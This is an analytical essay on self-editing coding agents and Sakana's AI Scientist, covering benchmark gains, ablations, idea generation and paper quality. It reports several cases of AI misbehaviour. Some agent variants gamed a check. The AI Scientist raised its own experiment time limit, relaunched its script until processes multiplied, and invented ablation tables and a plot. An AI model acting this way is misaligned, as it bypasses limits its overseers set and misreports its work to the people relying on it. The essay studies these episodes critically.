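The best score on a 50-task subset of Polyglot rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The difference more likely arose because the system had picked the highest of many noisy scores than because the 50 tasks were easier. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, so the subset was probably not much easier than the full benchmark.

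Most of the improvements were practical. Agents became able to view specific lines of a file and replace a specific passage. Some made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one. One change in the best SWE-bench agent's lineage makes the agent check its solution and retry if the solution is empty or changes only test files.

These changes also helped on other tasks and, to varying degrees, with other models. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the first agent. But with two versions of Claude, the best Polyglot agent beat the first agent by little more than one percentage point, or about three tasks out of 225. In a separate experiment with a different objective, some variants gamed a check instead of solving the problem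 it was meant to detect.

The scores are now out of date. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, only a command-line tool, and it solved 53.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified before any self-improvement. Researchers also trust the benchmark less than they did. Zhang and colleagues already thought that models had probably seen SWE-bench in training, and concerns about such contamination led Wang and colleagues to add a test on SWE-bench-Live, which has more recent tasks. Contamination probably raises the scores of all agents that use the same model, so it casts more doubt on the 50% score than on the improvement from 20%.

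### Removing the archive and the self-editing

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three altered versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version that always edits the latest agent keeps no archive of alternatives, and it barely improved on the starting agent. It is a weak baseline, though, because it accepts any change that leaves the agent able to edit code, so one bad change harms every agent after it. Its failure shows that a search needs some way to return to an earlier agent. That could simply be the best agent so far, so the result doesn't show that mediocre agents are worth keeping.

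The greedy version, which always edits the best agent, can do that too, but it finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot. This is the paper's best evidence for the stepping-stone argument. The Polyglot gap is only four tasks out of 50, but three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the greedy version's 30.0% is well outside their usual range. However, Zhang and colleagues report just one score per benchmark for the greedy version, and a search that always builds on a single agent could easily vary more between runs.

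Noise in the scores could also explain the gap. The agent with the highest score may have been lucky, and a greedy search will keep editing it until one of its children beats that score. The full system spreads its edits over many agents, so a lucky score affects it less. It could therefore do better even if detours through truly worse agents have no special value. Retesting the leading agents on more tasks before each choice would help to separate the two explanations.

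In the version without self-editing, the archive kept growing but the first agent wrote every change. Scores rose early and then levelled off. Only 32.5% of the new agents in this version could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. This suggests that agents became better at editing agents, which matters for self-improvement but has little to do with stepping stones.

### The dips in the best agent's lineage

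Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The full system still built on both, which a greedy search would not have done.

On the ancestry test, this slightly supports the argument. Suppose an agent's true success rate on tasks like these is 40%. Its score on a sample of 60 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so an edit with no effect would appear to lower the score about half the time. A long lineage would probably contain a few such dips even if no edit had made an agent worse.

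Zhang and colleagues also report that many paths to improvement passed through lower-scoring agents, and that a few agents had unusually many successful descendants. They single out one, node 24. Its edit removed the command that overwrites a whole file and added one that replaces a specific passage, with an error message if the passage is missing or appears more than once. The edit was clearly useful, but most programmers would have recognised its value immediately, so it doesn't show that valuable steps are impossible to foresee.

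### Judging an agent by its descendants

Two dips in one lineage can't establish how well scores predict later success in general. Wang and colleagues studied this across whole trees of agents. They borrow the word "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the score that the best agent in its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search. If the search picks its final agent correctly,

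CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)],

where *a*′ ranges over the clade of *a*, and *U*(*a*′) is the share of tasks that *a*′ solves.

Nobody can know this value during a run, so their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

estimated CMP(*a*) = *S* / (*S* + *F*),

where *S* and *F* count all the tasks that *a* and its descendants have passed and failed so far.

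Suppose agent X solved 4 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 6 and 8 of 10, while agent Y solved 5 of 10 and its children solved 3 and 4. Y scored higher than X, but the estimated CMP is 18/30, or 60%, for X and 12/30, or 40%, for Y, so the system would be more likely to edit X next. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution that reflects *S* and *F*, then edits the agent with the highest draw. Agents with few results have wider distributions, so they sometimes get the highest draw.

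For an agent without children, the estimate is just its own score. The system can therefore identify an agent as a stepping stone only after that agent's descendants start to do well. Until then, some other mechanism, such as random choice, has to keep the agent available.

### How well scores predicted descendants

After the searches finished, Wang and colleagues found the highest score among each agent's descendants and calculated how strongly it correlated with the number each system used to choose parents. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. The comparison included SICA, another self-editing system, which always builds on its best agent so far. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the predictor was the agent's own score. The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more test results.

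| System and predictor | SWE-bench | SWE-bench, weighted | Polyglot | Polyglot, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.406 | 0.285 | 0.357 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, estimated CMP | 0.512 | 0.778 | 0.873 | 0.626 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicted its best descendant's score, accounting for between 8% and 20% of the variation. This result gives the stepping-stone argument some support on the prediction test. But the correlations were all positive, so higher-scoring agents still tended to have higher-scoring best descendants. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, by contrast, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than random scoring.

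The calculation may also understate how well an agent's score predicts the quality of its descendants. The first agent in a run tends to score badly, but every other agent descends from it, so its best descendant is normally the best agent of the whole run. Other early agents also tend to have low scores and many descendants, and having more descendants makes a high maximum more likely. This lowers the correlation even if better agents usually produce better children, and noise in the scores lowers it further. A cleaner experiment would give each agent in a sample the same number of children and compare the results.

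The higher figures for the estimated CMP also need careful interpretation. When predicting an agent's best descendant, Wang and colleagues sensibly guarded against circular reasoning by leaving out the agent's own results and the entire branch containing that descendant. However, the same predictor has different correlations for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the figures evidently come from different trees. Part of the estimated CMP's apparent advantage could therefore come from the tree that the Huxley-Gödel Machine grew. Calculating both predictors on the same tree would have avoided this problem.

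### Reruns and successors

Wang and colleagues also reran the older systems with newer models, which makes their paper a partial replication of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each system could make 800 attempts at benchmark tasks. For SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited the agents and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks, while two open Qwen models did these jobs for Polyglot.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
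|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

Self-editing helped again when a different research team tried it with different models. But on SWE-bench, choosing parents by their clades gained only two tasks out of 60 over the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine beat SICA by only two tasks, even though SICA had stopped working properly after 360 attempts. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA were less than two percentage points apart. Keeping mediocre agents therefore helped much less than in the original ablation.

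The short runs may be one reason. With 800 attempts, a system can test only about 13 agents on all 60 tasks, which leaves little time for an indirect path to lead to a better agent. SICA also differs from the greedy ablation in that its agents can read the whole history of the search.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead tests agents one task at a time and adds a new agent only when *N*^0.6 is at least the number of existing agents, where *N* is the number of attempts so far. After 800 attempts, this rule allows about 55 agents, many of them barely tested. In a longer run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the final agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent with the same model.

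*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but changed what an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed it one failed attempt at one task. This one can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. With a small open model from 2026, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. An agent can now help a later agent succeed without being its ancestor, so a record of parents and children no longer includes every stepping stone.

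Liu and colleagues support their design with a simulation, but it can't test whether detours through worse agents are useful. It represents each agent as a list of components that are either right or wrong, and measures progress by how many are still wrong. Every correct repair therefore counts as progress, whatever the other components are. The stepping-stone argument is about cases where a search has to get worse before it can get better, and those never arise in this simulation.

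*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding and lets agents edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. The original system relied on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at modifying agents. That is plausible when the task is coding, but there is no reason to expect that getting better at an unrelated task will make an agent a better programmer.

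### Routes to a goal that people chose

In the coding experiments, people chose the benchmark and the agents could not replace it, so the results are about how to reach a given goal. They moderately support the claim that a search should sometimes build on agents that currently score badly. The experiments did not test whether a system would choose worthwhile goals if it could, or whether it should give up one goal for another, as Stanley did when an alien face began to look like a car.

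The experiments also do not test what happens when agents move away from the initial goal. Even a low-scoring ancestor of the best agent was a coding agent built for the same job. If a child became excellent at explaining code to beginners but worse at fixing bugs, the system would record only the lower score and would rarely choose it as a parent. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the set of tasks evolve along with the agents, so that a single objective no longer limits the search, but they leave that for future work.

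## The AI Scientist's edited time limits

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code, as their designers intended. In August 2024, news reports described another system, the AI Scientist, that had apparently done something similar without being asked. The AI Scientist picks an idea in machine learning, runs experiments on it and writes a paper about the results. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed it with university researchers, announced that when some experiments ran too long, the system had tried to extend the time limit instead of making its code faster.

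The announcement described the system as modifying "its own execution script". That phrase could mean the program that runs the AI Scientist or the experiment that the AI Scientist was meant to modify. Much of the dispute about the episode depends on which meaning is correct.

### What the prompt asked for

For each research topic, Lu and colleagues supplied a template that includes experiment.py, a short script that trains a small neural network. Once the system has chosen an idea, a coding assistant called Aider edits this script to test the idea, using a language model to determine the changes. After each edit, a separate program, the runner, executes the script and sends back the outcome.

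The prompt gives the model the idea, the maximum number of runs and the results of the unmodified script. It says that after each change "we will run the command" and then gives the command that starts experiment.py. A sentence in capitals requires the proposed change to use this command format. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't mention a time limit.

The AI Scientist limited each experiment to 7,200 seconds, or two hours. The model could try up to five experiments per idea, with up to four attempts at each. The system treated a time-out like a crash, reporting it to the model as an error to fix before the next attempt. In the example Sakana AI published, the error was that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds.

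Lu and colleagues limited the experiments to keep costs down. They did most of the work in a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. That comes to 1,344 processor-hours, or less than five for each of the system's 290 completed papers. If an experiment ran on one processor, a four-hour run would have used most of one paper's share.

### Three costly edits

In one run, the model added a command to experiment.py that started the script again. Each copy launched another, and Python processes multiplied until someone had to intervene. The model's stated purpose was to have the next experiment start automatically when the current one finished.

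In another run, the edited script saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network's current state, after every update step. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. Checkpoints of 100 megabytes each would fill a terabyte after 10,000 steps, so this doesn't require a large network.

The time-limit edits happened in more than one case. A screenshot from Sakana AI's post, which Dharna and colleagues reproduce, shows the limit being raised from two hours to four. The model's text includes a proposal to either increase the limit or add some way to handle time-outs. Lu and colleagues do not give the number of time-outs or say how often the model responded by shortening the run, so nobody can tell how common the behaviour was. They also describe the edits only as attempts and do not report whether any experiment ran for four hours.

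### Seeking resources or fixing an error

Lu and colleagues call the time-limit edits creative, but they warn that "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints" has potential implications for AI safety. Some commentators saw the edits as a small example of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as money or computing power, because these help with almost any goal. In their view, a system whose goal was to write papers had tried to get more computing time, more storage and more copies of itself.

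The storage episode doesn't fit this reading well. A system that seeks resources should end up with something it can use, and nothing suggests that the model had any use for thousands of checkpoints. Saving one after every step also slows the run, which makes a time-out more likely. The relaunch was no more useful, because the extra copies of the script competed for the same machine. Only the longer time limit would have helped an experiment.

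Critics of this reading have a more ordinary explanation, that the relaunch came from an ambiguous prompt. Lu and colleagues wrote "we will run the command" to mean that the runner would start the script and the model didn't have to do anything. But the prompt never mentions the runner. A model could think its change should include running the command, especially since the next sentence requires the change to use that command format. Adding a call to experiment.py would then be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions.

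The time-limit edit is even easier to explain this way. The model received an error and had to fix it by editing a file, and as far as the published prompt shows, no rule distinguished the limit from anything else in that file. The model also had to compare its results with those of the unmodified script, and shortening the run by cutting training steps could have made that comparison unfair. Making the code faster without changing the experiment is harder. A student might have asked for more time, but the model had nobody to ask in the automated loop.

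A system that treats every obstacle as a bug is risky to leave unattended, whether or not it is seeking resources. A careful programmer would have guessed that somebody had a reason for the two-hour limit, even if the instructions didn't mention one. But if the cause is a misunderstanding, the remedy may be simpler, because clearer instructions could prevent much of it.

### Which file the model edited

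The code that Lu and colleagues released supports part of the ordinary explanation. In it, the time limit is enforced by the runner, which is in a file that the model does not edit. The screenshot instead shows a change to a check on how much time has passed since the script started. The released versions of experiment.py contain similar timing code, but it only measures the time. Most likely, an earlier version of the script stopped itself after two hours, and the model changed that number.

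If so, the limit was in the same file as the network and the training loop, and the prompt told the model to edit that file. The model had changed part of its experiment, not the program that supervised it. In the released version, the same edit would have had no effect, because the runner would still have stopped the script after two hours.

News coverage blurred this distinction. The technology site Slashdot quoted an Ars Technica report in which the system began "modifying its own code". NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) quotes the same report as "attempting to modify its own experiment code". Ars Technica may have corrected the sentence between the two quotations. The second version is closer to the paper, in which Lu and colleagues describe the relaunch command as being "in the experiment file".

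The comparison with the released code leaves some doubt because the screenshots don't match any of the experiment logs released with it. The case for an earlier version therefore rests on how similar the timing code looks. That earlier version could have included a comment with an instruction not to change the limit. If it did, the model ignored an explicit rule, and the charge of bypassing a constraint would be much stronger. The original script and the full log of the run would show whether this happened, and one of the critics publicly asked the developers for clarification.

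### The sandbox in the 2026 account

The closest answer seems to be the account that Dharna and colleagues published two years later. Two of them, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, had also worked on the AI Scientist, and the account includes a new statement from the system's developers. In it, the developers repeat that the system modified and launched its own execution script, but they do not discuss the difference between the script and the runner, or the wording of the prompt.

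The developers also describe the edits as "sneaky" ways to run code for longer. That word implies concealment, but the name of the file and the proposed change both appeared openly in the model's text. The relaunch also doesn't look like an attempt to get around the time limit, given the model's stated purpose.

The two accounts differ most on the sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach or use. In 2026 the developers stated that the AI Scientist ran its code "within a controlled sandbox", and Dharna and colleagues add that it sometimes targeted the sandbox. In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing". They recommended running it in a container, restricting its internet access and limiting its storage. They also reported that the system occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which added to their safety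 concerns.

These descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since minimal sandboxing is more than none and a time limit is a form of control, but the 2024 description fits the episodes better. A sandbox with a sensible storage cap would have stopped the checkpoints long before they reached a terabyte, and a cap on processes would have stopped the relaunching script without human intervention. The earlier account also deserves more weight because Lu and colleagues wrote it soon after the events and admitted a weakness in their own set-up. There were hardly any barriers in place, but readers of the later account alone would probably conclude that the model had broken through one.

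Where the time limit is set matters more in later versions of the AI Scientist. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which the system receives no template and writes its own starting script. Designers who use this mode can't put a time limit in the script beforehand, so they have to enforce one from outside the script.

### The missing folder

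The same freedom to edit code also helped Lu and colleagues. They had forgotten to create the results folder for their template on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has learned its training examples. They report that The AI Scientist caught and fixed the error in every successful run that produced a paper.

A run that failed to fix the error may never have produced a paper, so the report doesn't show how often the model detected the problem. Still, the four language models tested completed 104 papers with this template, so the repair was probably routine.

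The model created the folder and extended the time limit without being asked. In both cases, it apparently ran into an error and edited the experiment to remove it, but the designers welcomed only the folder. A ban on all unrequested edits would have prevented that useful repair along with the harmful changes. Telling the model that the time limit was fixed would still have let it create the folder.

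Such a sentence would also help researchers choose between the two readings. They could give a model many experiments that run out of time and include the sentence in half of the prompts. If the model stopped raising the limit when the sentence was included, misunderstanding would be a good explanation for the original edits. If it still raised the limit, it would be disregarding a constraint it had read. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison, and a test on current models might not show why the 2024 models behaved as they did.

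### The same question by other means

The model was still testing the idea it had started with when it made these edits, so none of them was agenda drift. The same is true of the glider system that throws harder, since its goal is still distance.

Because the outer loop was open in these experiments, an edited time limit also had little chance to influence which questions came next.

The greater risk was to the results, since a method that trains for four hours may beat a two-hour baseline only because it trained longer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system had difficulty running fair comparisons that control for running time, which often led to misleading conclusions. They stored a copy of every file the system executed, so a reader could find the changed limit by comparing a script with its template.

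The episodes also provide little evidence about stepping stones. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Dharna and colleagues trace any later discovery to the extra time, the checkpoints or the relaunched script. The system did need the missing folder to save its results and write a paper about them, but any programmer could have predicted that, so the folder was a prerequisite rather than a stepping stone.

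## The AI Scientist's choice of ideas and the papers that resulted

The AI Scientist chose its questions in a step before the experiments, so the edited time limits affected how long the experiments could run but not which questions they addressed. Lu and colleagues published the prompts for that step, the complete list of ideas from one run, and the number of papers from every run. Readers can therefore examine this system's agenda much more closely than Voyager's.

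### How the system chose its ideas

Three templates set the topics. The first trains small diffusion models, which generate data by starting with random noise and removing it in many steps. The data are points on a plane that form simple shapes, such as a circle or a dinosaur. The second trains a small language model to predict text one character at a time. The third is for studying grokking in a network that learns arithmetic.

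Lu and colleagues ran each template with four language models, each of which added 50 ideas to simple seed ideas such as changing the learning rate. The prompt casts the model as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish an important paper. The model gets the template's code and all the ideas so far. It must propose "the next impactful and creative idea" that the code makes feasible, and explain how it differs from the earlier ones. The idea should also matter beyond the dataset, although the system can test it only by editing one short script and can't download other data.

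The model writes a title and an experimental plan for each idea, and scores the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It then checks the literature with up to ten searches on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and sees the abstracts of the top ten results each time. It is prompted to be "a harsh critic for novelty" and to reject any idea that significantly overlaps with a published paper.

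In the full design, the system adds review scores for finished papers to the archive. In the reported runs, however, it generated all its ideas without waiting for reviews, so the scores could not influence them. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, a 2026 benchmark study of several such systems, describes this version as a linear pipeline with no integrated review.

### Fifty ideas about grokking

The published list comes from a run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the grokking template. The seed idea was to vary the batch size, the number of examples used for each update. The model's first proposals instead vary things such as the size of the network, the optimiser or the noise in the data. Every title concerns grokking, as expected from the template.

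The scores the AI Scientist gave its own ideas are almost useless for choosing between them. Of the 50 ideas, 48 received a 9 for interestingness and the other two an 8. All but one received an 8 or a 9 for novelty. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to overrate their own ideas, but the lack of variation is a separate problem, since scores that were all too high by the same amount could still be used to rank the ideas.

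The run also repeated ideas. Ideas 15 and 46 have the same name, "mutual_information_grokking", and both track how much information different parts of the network share during training. They differ mainly in how they estimate it. Ideas 19 and 32 both raise the learning rate for 100 steps at chosen moments, tenfold in idea 19 and fivefold in idea 32. Ideas 20 and 47 both look for small subnetworks that can learn the task alone. The literature check rejected both subnetwork ideas but accepted both mutual information ideas, since it compares each idea only with published papers and not with other ideas in the run.

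The plans also became more alike. Thirteen of them, all after idea 17, use nearly the same words to describe a step that plots some new quantity alongside the grokking curve. The quantity changes, but the experiment is largely the same. The prompt shows the model its earlier ideas in full, so the model may have been imitating a growing set of similar plans. It may also have run out of settings to vary in a short script. This is mild, repetitive agenda drift, and it happened even though the prompt explicitly asked for something different.

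### From ideas to papers

The table gives the results of all twelve runs. The number of ideas includes the seeds, each model judged the novelty of its own ideas, and the scores come from an automated reviewer.

| Template | Model | Ideas | Judged novel | Papers | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 49 | 38 | 3.82 | 6 |
| Diffusion | GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 16 | 3.70 | 5 |
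| Diffusion | DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 42 | 31 | 3.32 | 5 |
| Diffusion | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 31 | 21 | 2.30 | 3 |
| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 50 | 20 | 4.05 | 5 |
| Language | GPT-4o | 52 | 44 | 16 | 3.25 | 5 |
| Language | DeepSeek Coder | 52 | 37 | 23 | 3.21 | 4 |
| Language | Llama 3.1 405B | 52 | 41 | 21 | 2.31 | 3 |
| Grokking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 47 | 25 | 3.44 | 5 |
| Grokking | GPT-4o | 51 | 51 | 13 | 2.92 | 3 |
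| Grokking | DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 46 | 36 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Grokking | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 36 | 30 | 2.00 | 3 |

The models judged 515 of their 616 ideas (84%) novel, and the system turned 290 ideas into papers. The novelty figures reflect how strict each model was more than how novel its ideas were. In the grokking runs, for example, GPT-4o accepted all 51 of its ideas, while Llama rejected 15 of its own.

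Practical difficulties eliminated more ideas than the literature check did. Lu and colleagues report that the coding assistant failed to implement a significant fraction of the ideas, and that many promising ones were too hard for it. GPT-4o also had trouble with LaTeX, the typesetting language for the papers. In its language-modelling run, 30 ideas got through their experiments but only 16 became papers. The finished papers are therefore a biased sample of what the models proposed. They probably favour small changes to the template, so anyone who judged the system's agenda by its papers alone would underestimate how ambitious its ideas were.

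### The automated reviewer

The scores come from GPT-4o, which reads the text of a paper and fills in the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five reviews and merges them into one. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, in 2022, and counted a score of 6 or more as a recommendation to accept.

The automated reviewer accepted 61% of the papers that the conference had accepted and rejected 69% of those it had rejected, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 65%. The comparable figure for human reviewers, from an experiment on how consistently NeurIPS reviewers judge papers, is 66%. But the human reviewers wrongly accepted 17% of the papers that should have been rejected, compared with 31% for the automated reviewer. This difference matters because the system can produce hundreds of weak papers in a week.

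Lu and colleagues also report that the automated reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while two individual human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.14 with each other. They take this as a sign that the automated reviewer agrees with the average reviewer better than people agree among themselves. But both correlations are very low, and an average of several reviewers' scores is easier to agree with than one reviewer's score because it is less noisy.

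According to the abstract, the system can produce papers that exceed the acceptance threshold. Only one of the twelve runs produced a paper that scored 6, which equals the threshold. The ten papers that Lu and colleagues chose to present scored between 3 and 5, so the reviewer would have rejected all of them.

If the outer loop had been closed, the reviewer's scores would have entered the archive and influenced the next ideas. The reviewer reads the manuscript without its code or figures, so the system would have learned mainly which papers sounded convincing.

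### Two papers that split the network

Lu and colleagues report that the system often produced very similar ideas across different runs and even different models. Two of the four diffusion papers they highlight are an example.

The first, "DualScale Diffusion", replaces the denoising network with two parallel branches. One receives the original point, and the other receives a version that a small extra layer has supposedly enlarged to bring out local detail. A third network sets the weight of each branch at each step. The second, "DualDiff", also uses two parallel networks, which it calls experts, and adds a training penalty that discourages them from doing the same thing.

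Lu and colleagues describe the second paper as "a radically different take on a similar idea". That seems generous, because both papers mainly propose splitting the network in two and combining the results, although the extra penalty is a real difference. In a third highlighted paper, the system adjusts the noise with two grids, one coarse and one fine, which repeats the first paper's contrast between overall shape and local detail. The four highlighted papers came from 106 completed diffusion papers, and someone choosing highlights would normally try to avoid repetition.

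The shared template is one likely cause, since every run started from the same short network and the same four shapes. The models had also probably learned from much of the same research literature, in which combining several networks or several scales is a standard way to improve results. Researchers could separate these causes by giving one model several unrelated templates on the same topic. If it still split networks in two, the tendency would come from the model.

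Lu and colleagues suggest giving the system recent papers as a source of new ideas, or letting it follow up its best ideas in more depth. The second suggestion would close the outer loop but could make the repetition worse. In the Picbreeder rebuild, the models could branch from any published image but kept returning to the same few.

### Papers that missed their own questions

The DualScale paper is also an example of a finished paper that doesn't answer its own question. The extra layer turns each point's two coordinates into four numbers, but the code passes only the first two of these to the local branch. That branch therefore receives no enlarged version of the point, so the paper's explanation in terms of local detail has little support.

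The method improved some results. On the dinosaur shape, the measured difference between generated and real points fell by 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. Lu and colleagues think the two branches may act as a mixture of experts, in which different parts of a network specialise in different inputs. If so, the system found something that worked without testing the question it set out to study. On another shape, the difference rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper reported this as a "3.3% improvement". The automated reviewer asked for more detail about the enlarging layer but did not identify the error.

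In the language-modelling runs, several ideas gave the network information about the text it was supposed to predict. The usual measure there is perplexity. If the model gives the correct character at position *i* the probability *pᵢ*, then over *N* characters

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the correct character a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4. A model that can see the character in advance can give it a probability of 1, which brings perplexity down to 1, the best possible value, so a leak of this kind looks like a breakthrough. Lu and colleagues say that these ideas "effectively cheat", but a programmer can cause the same leak by accident, for example by averaging over neighbouring positions on both sides. As with the false skill labels in ACES, the fact that the system kept whatever scored well is enough to explain the result.

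Another paper, "StyleFusion", claims to help a language model adapt to different writing styles. The labels meant to identify the style of each text appear to be random and to change at every update. If so, the network can't have learned anything about style from them. Lu and colleagues suspect that the method worked simply because it made the network larger. The reviewer gave the paper a 5, the joint highest score among the ten.

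In rare cases, the system invented results. An early version of the writing prompt required every paper to include ablation studies, even if the system hadn't run any, and the system sometimes made up an entire table of them. Lu and colleagues largely solved this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed. GPT-4 similarly proposed a nonexistent copper sword when prompted for better equipment.

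The plan for DualScale describes a reasonable experiment on global and local features. The developers found DualScale's faults by comparing the code with the claims. They also checked the paper's main table against the experimental logs, and every number matched, so accurate numbers did not guarantee a correct explanation.

### Borrowed ideas and outside evaluations

A literature search can also miss work that already exists under another name. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that 50 research documents written by language models might have copied, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to judge how novel such ideas seemed. The 13 experts concluded that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from one, without acknowledging the source.

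The 24% is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts given the same task would find borrowing in proposals written by people. Gupta and Pruthi also tested automated plagiarism detectors on ideas that a language model had deliberately copied, and found the detectors inadequate. This casts doubt on the AI Scientist's literature check, in which a model reads a few pages of abstracts and decides whether its own idea is new. For the 515 ideas that passed, the check shows only that the model found no close match.

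Most of the evidence about the papers comes from the system's developers, who were frank about its faults but chose which papers to discuss. Beel, Kan and Baumgart published an outside evaluation, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), and summarized their verdict in the subtitle, "Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?" But they also write that AI systems are increasingly able to generate research ideas and design experiments.

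### Grokking as compression

One of the system's weaker papers is also its best candidate for a stepping stone. It is called "Grokking Through Compression", and it asks whether a network groks when it finds a shorter description of what it has learned. The idea comes from the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model *M* of some data *D* that makes the total

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

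as small as possible. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe the data once the model is known.

Suppose a network has to add two numbers between 0 and 96 and give the remainder after dividing by 97. It could memorise all 97 × 97 = 9,409 answers, which takes a long description, or learn the rule, which takes a short one. Only the rule helps with sums the network has not seen. If networks memorise first and find the rule later, their description length should fall at about the time they begin to generalise.

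The system tested this crudely, by counting the network's parameters above some threshold. This measure would give the same score to a network with 1,000 identical large parameters and one with 1,000 unrelated large parameters, even though the first can be described with one number and a count, while the second needs every parameter listed. Lu and colleagues found that the count did correlate with grokking, and thought the idea particularly interesting but poorly executed. The system's paper also lacked a section on related work and included an invented plot, and the reviewer gave it a 3.

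Four months after the AI Scientist's release, Branton DeMoss and colleagues published *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024). According to Dharna and colleagues, it explores "effectively the same idea" in more depth and with better execution than the AI Scientist did. Jeff Clune, who helped develop the AI Scientist, noticed the resemblance and speculated that it was convergent evolution, with people and a machine drawing on the same literature and arriving at similar hypotheses.

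That seems the most likely explanation. Four months is a short time to read a machine-written paper, take up its idea and complete a stronger study, so the later project may well have been under way already. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* cites several older works on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. These are a more obvious source than a paper that counted large parameters. Dharna and colleagues say that the AI Scientist proposed to track Kolmogorov complexity, but their account makes the two papers sound more alike than the 2024 description does.

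Earlier work had also connected grokking to complexity. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that a network first finds a complex solution that fits its training examples, because such solutions are easy to reach, and only later finds a simpler one that generalises. The paper appeared about ten months before the AI Scientist's release. Idea 22 in the published list of grokking ideas is also to study description length, and it is probably either the source of the highlighted paper or closely related to it. The model gave the idea a 9 for novelty, and it passed the literature check.

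Similar ideas do not make the AI Scientist's paper a stepping stone unless the later researchers used it. Showing that they did requires evidence such as a citation or a statement from them. Even a confirmed link would only weakly support Lehman and Stanley's argument, because anyone who knew the 2023 paper could have foreseen the next step. The two papers also share a topic, so the case provides no evidence about whether distant work can turn out to be relevant.

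The coincidence may still be some evidence that the system chooses good questions, since people independently considered this one worth a full study. But the system generated hundreds of ideas about well-studied topics, and some would probably match later papers by chance. A fair test would count how many of all 50 grokking ideas later appeared in human work and compare that with the same count for a list of ideas from graduate students. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Dharna and colleagues report such a count.

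The low review score illustrates a risk of closing the outer loop. A system that learned from its reviews might have avoided the description-length idea after the paper on it scored a 3. The reviewer gives one score for the whole paper, so the score doesn't distinguish a good question answered badly from a bad question. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, low-scoring agents kept a small chance of becoming parents, and a research system would need a similar rule to return to ideas like this one.

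### The second version

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) introduced the AI Scientist-v2, which, unlike the first version, doesn't need a template. It starts with something like a grant proposal, searches the literature while it develops the idea, and then writes its own code. The team had found that the first version often led to short-sighted experiments. They contrast that version with human science, which they say relies partly on collecting stepping stones.

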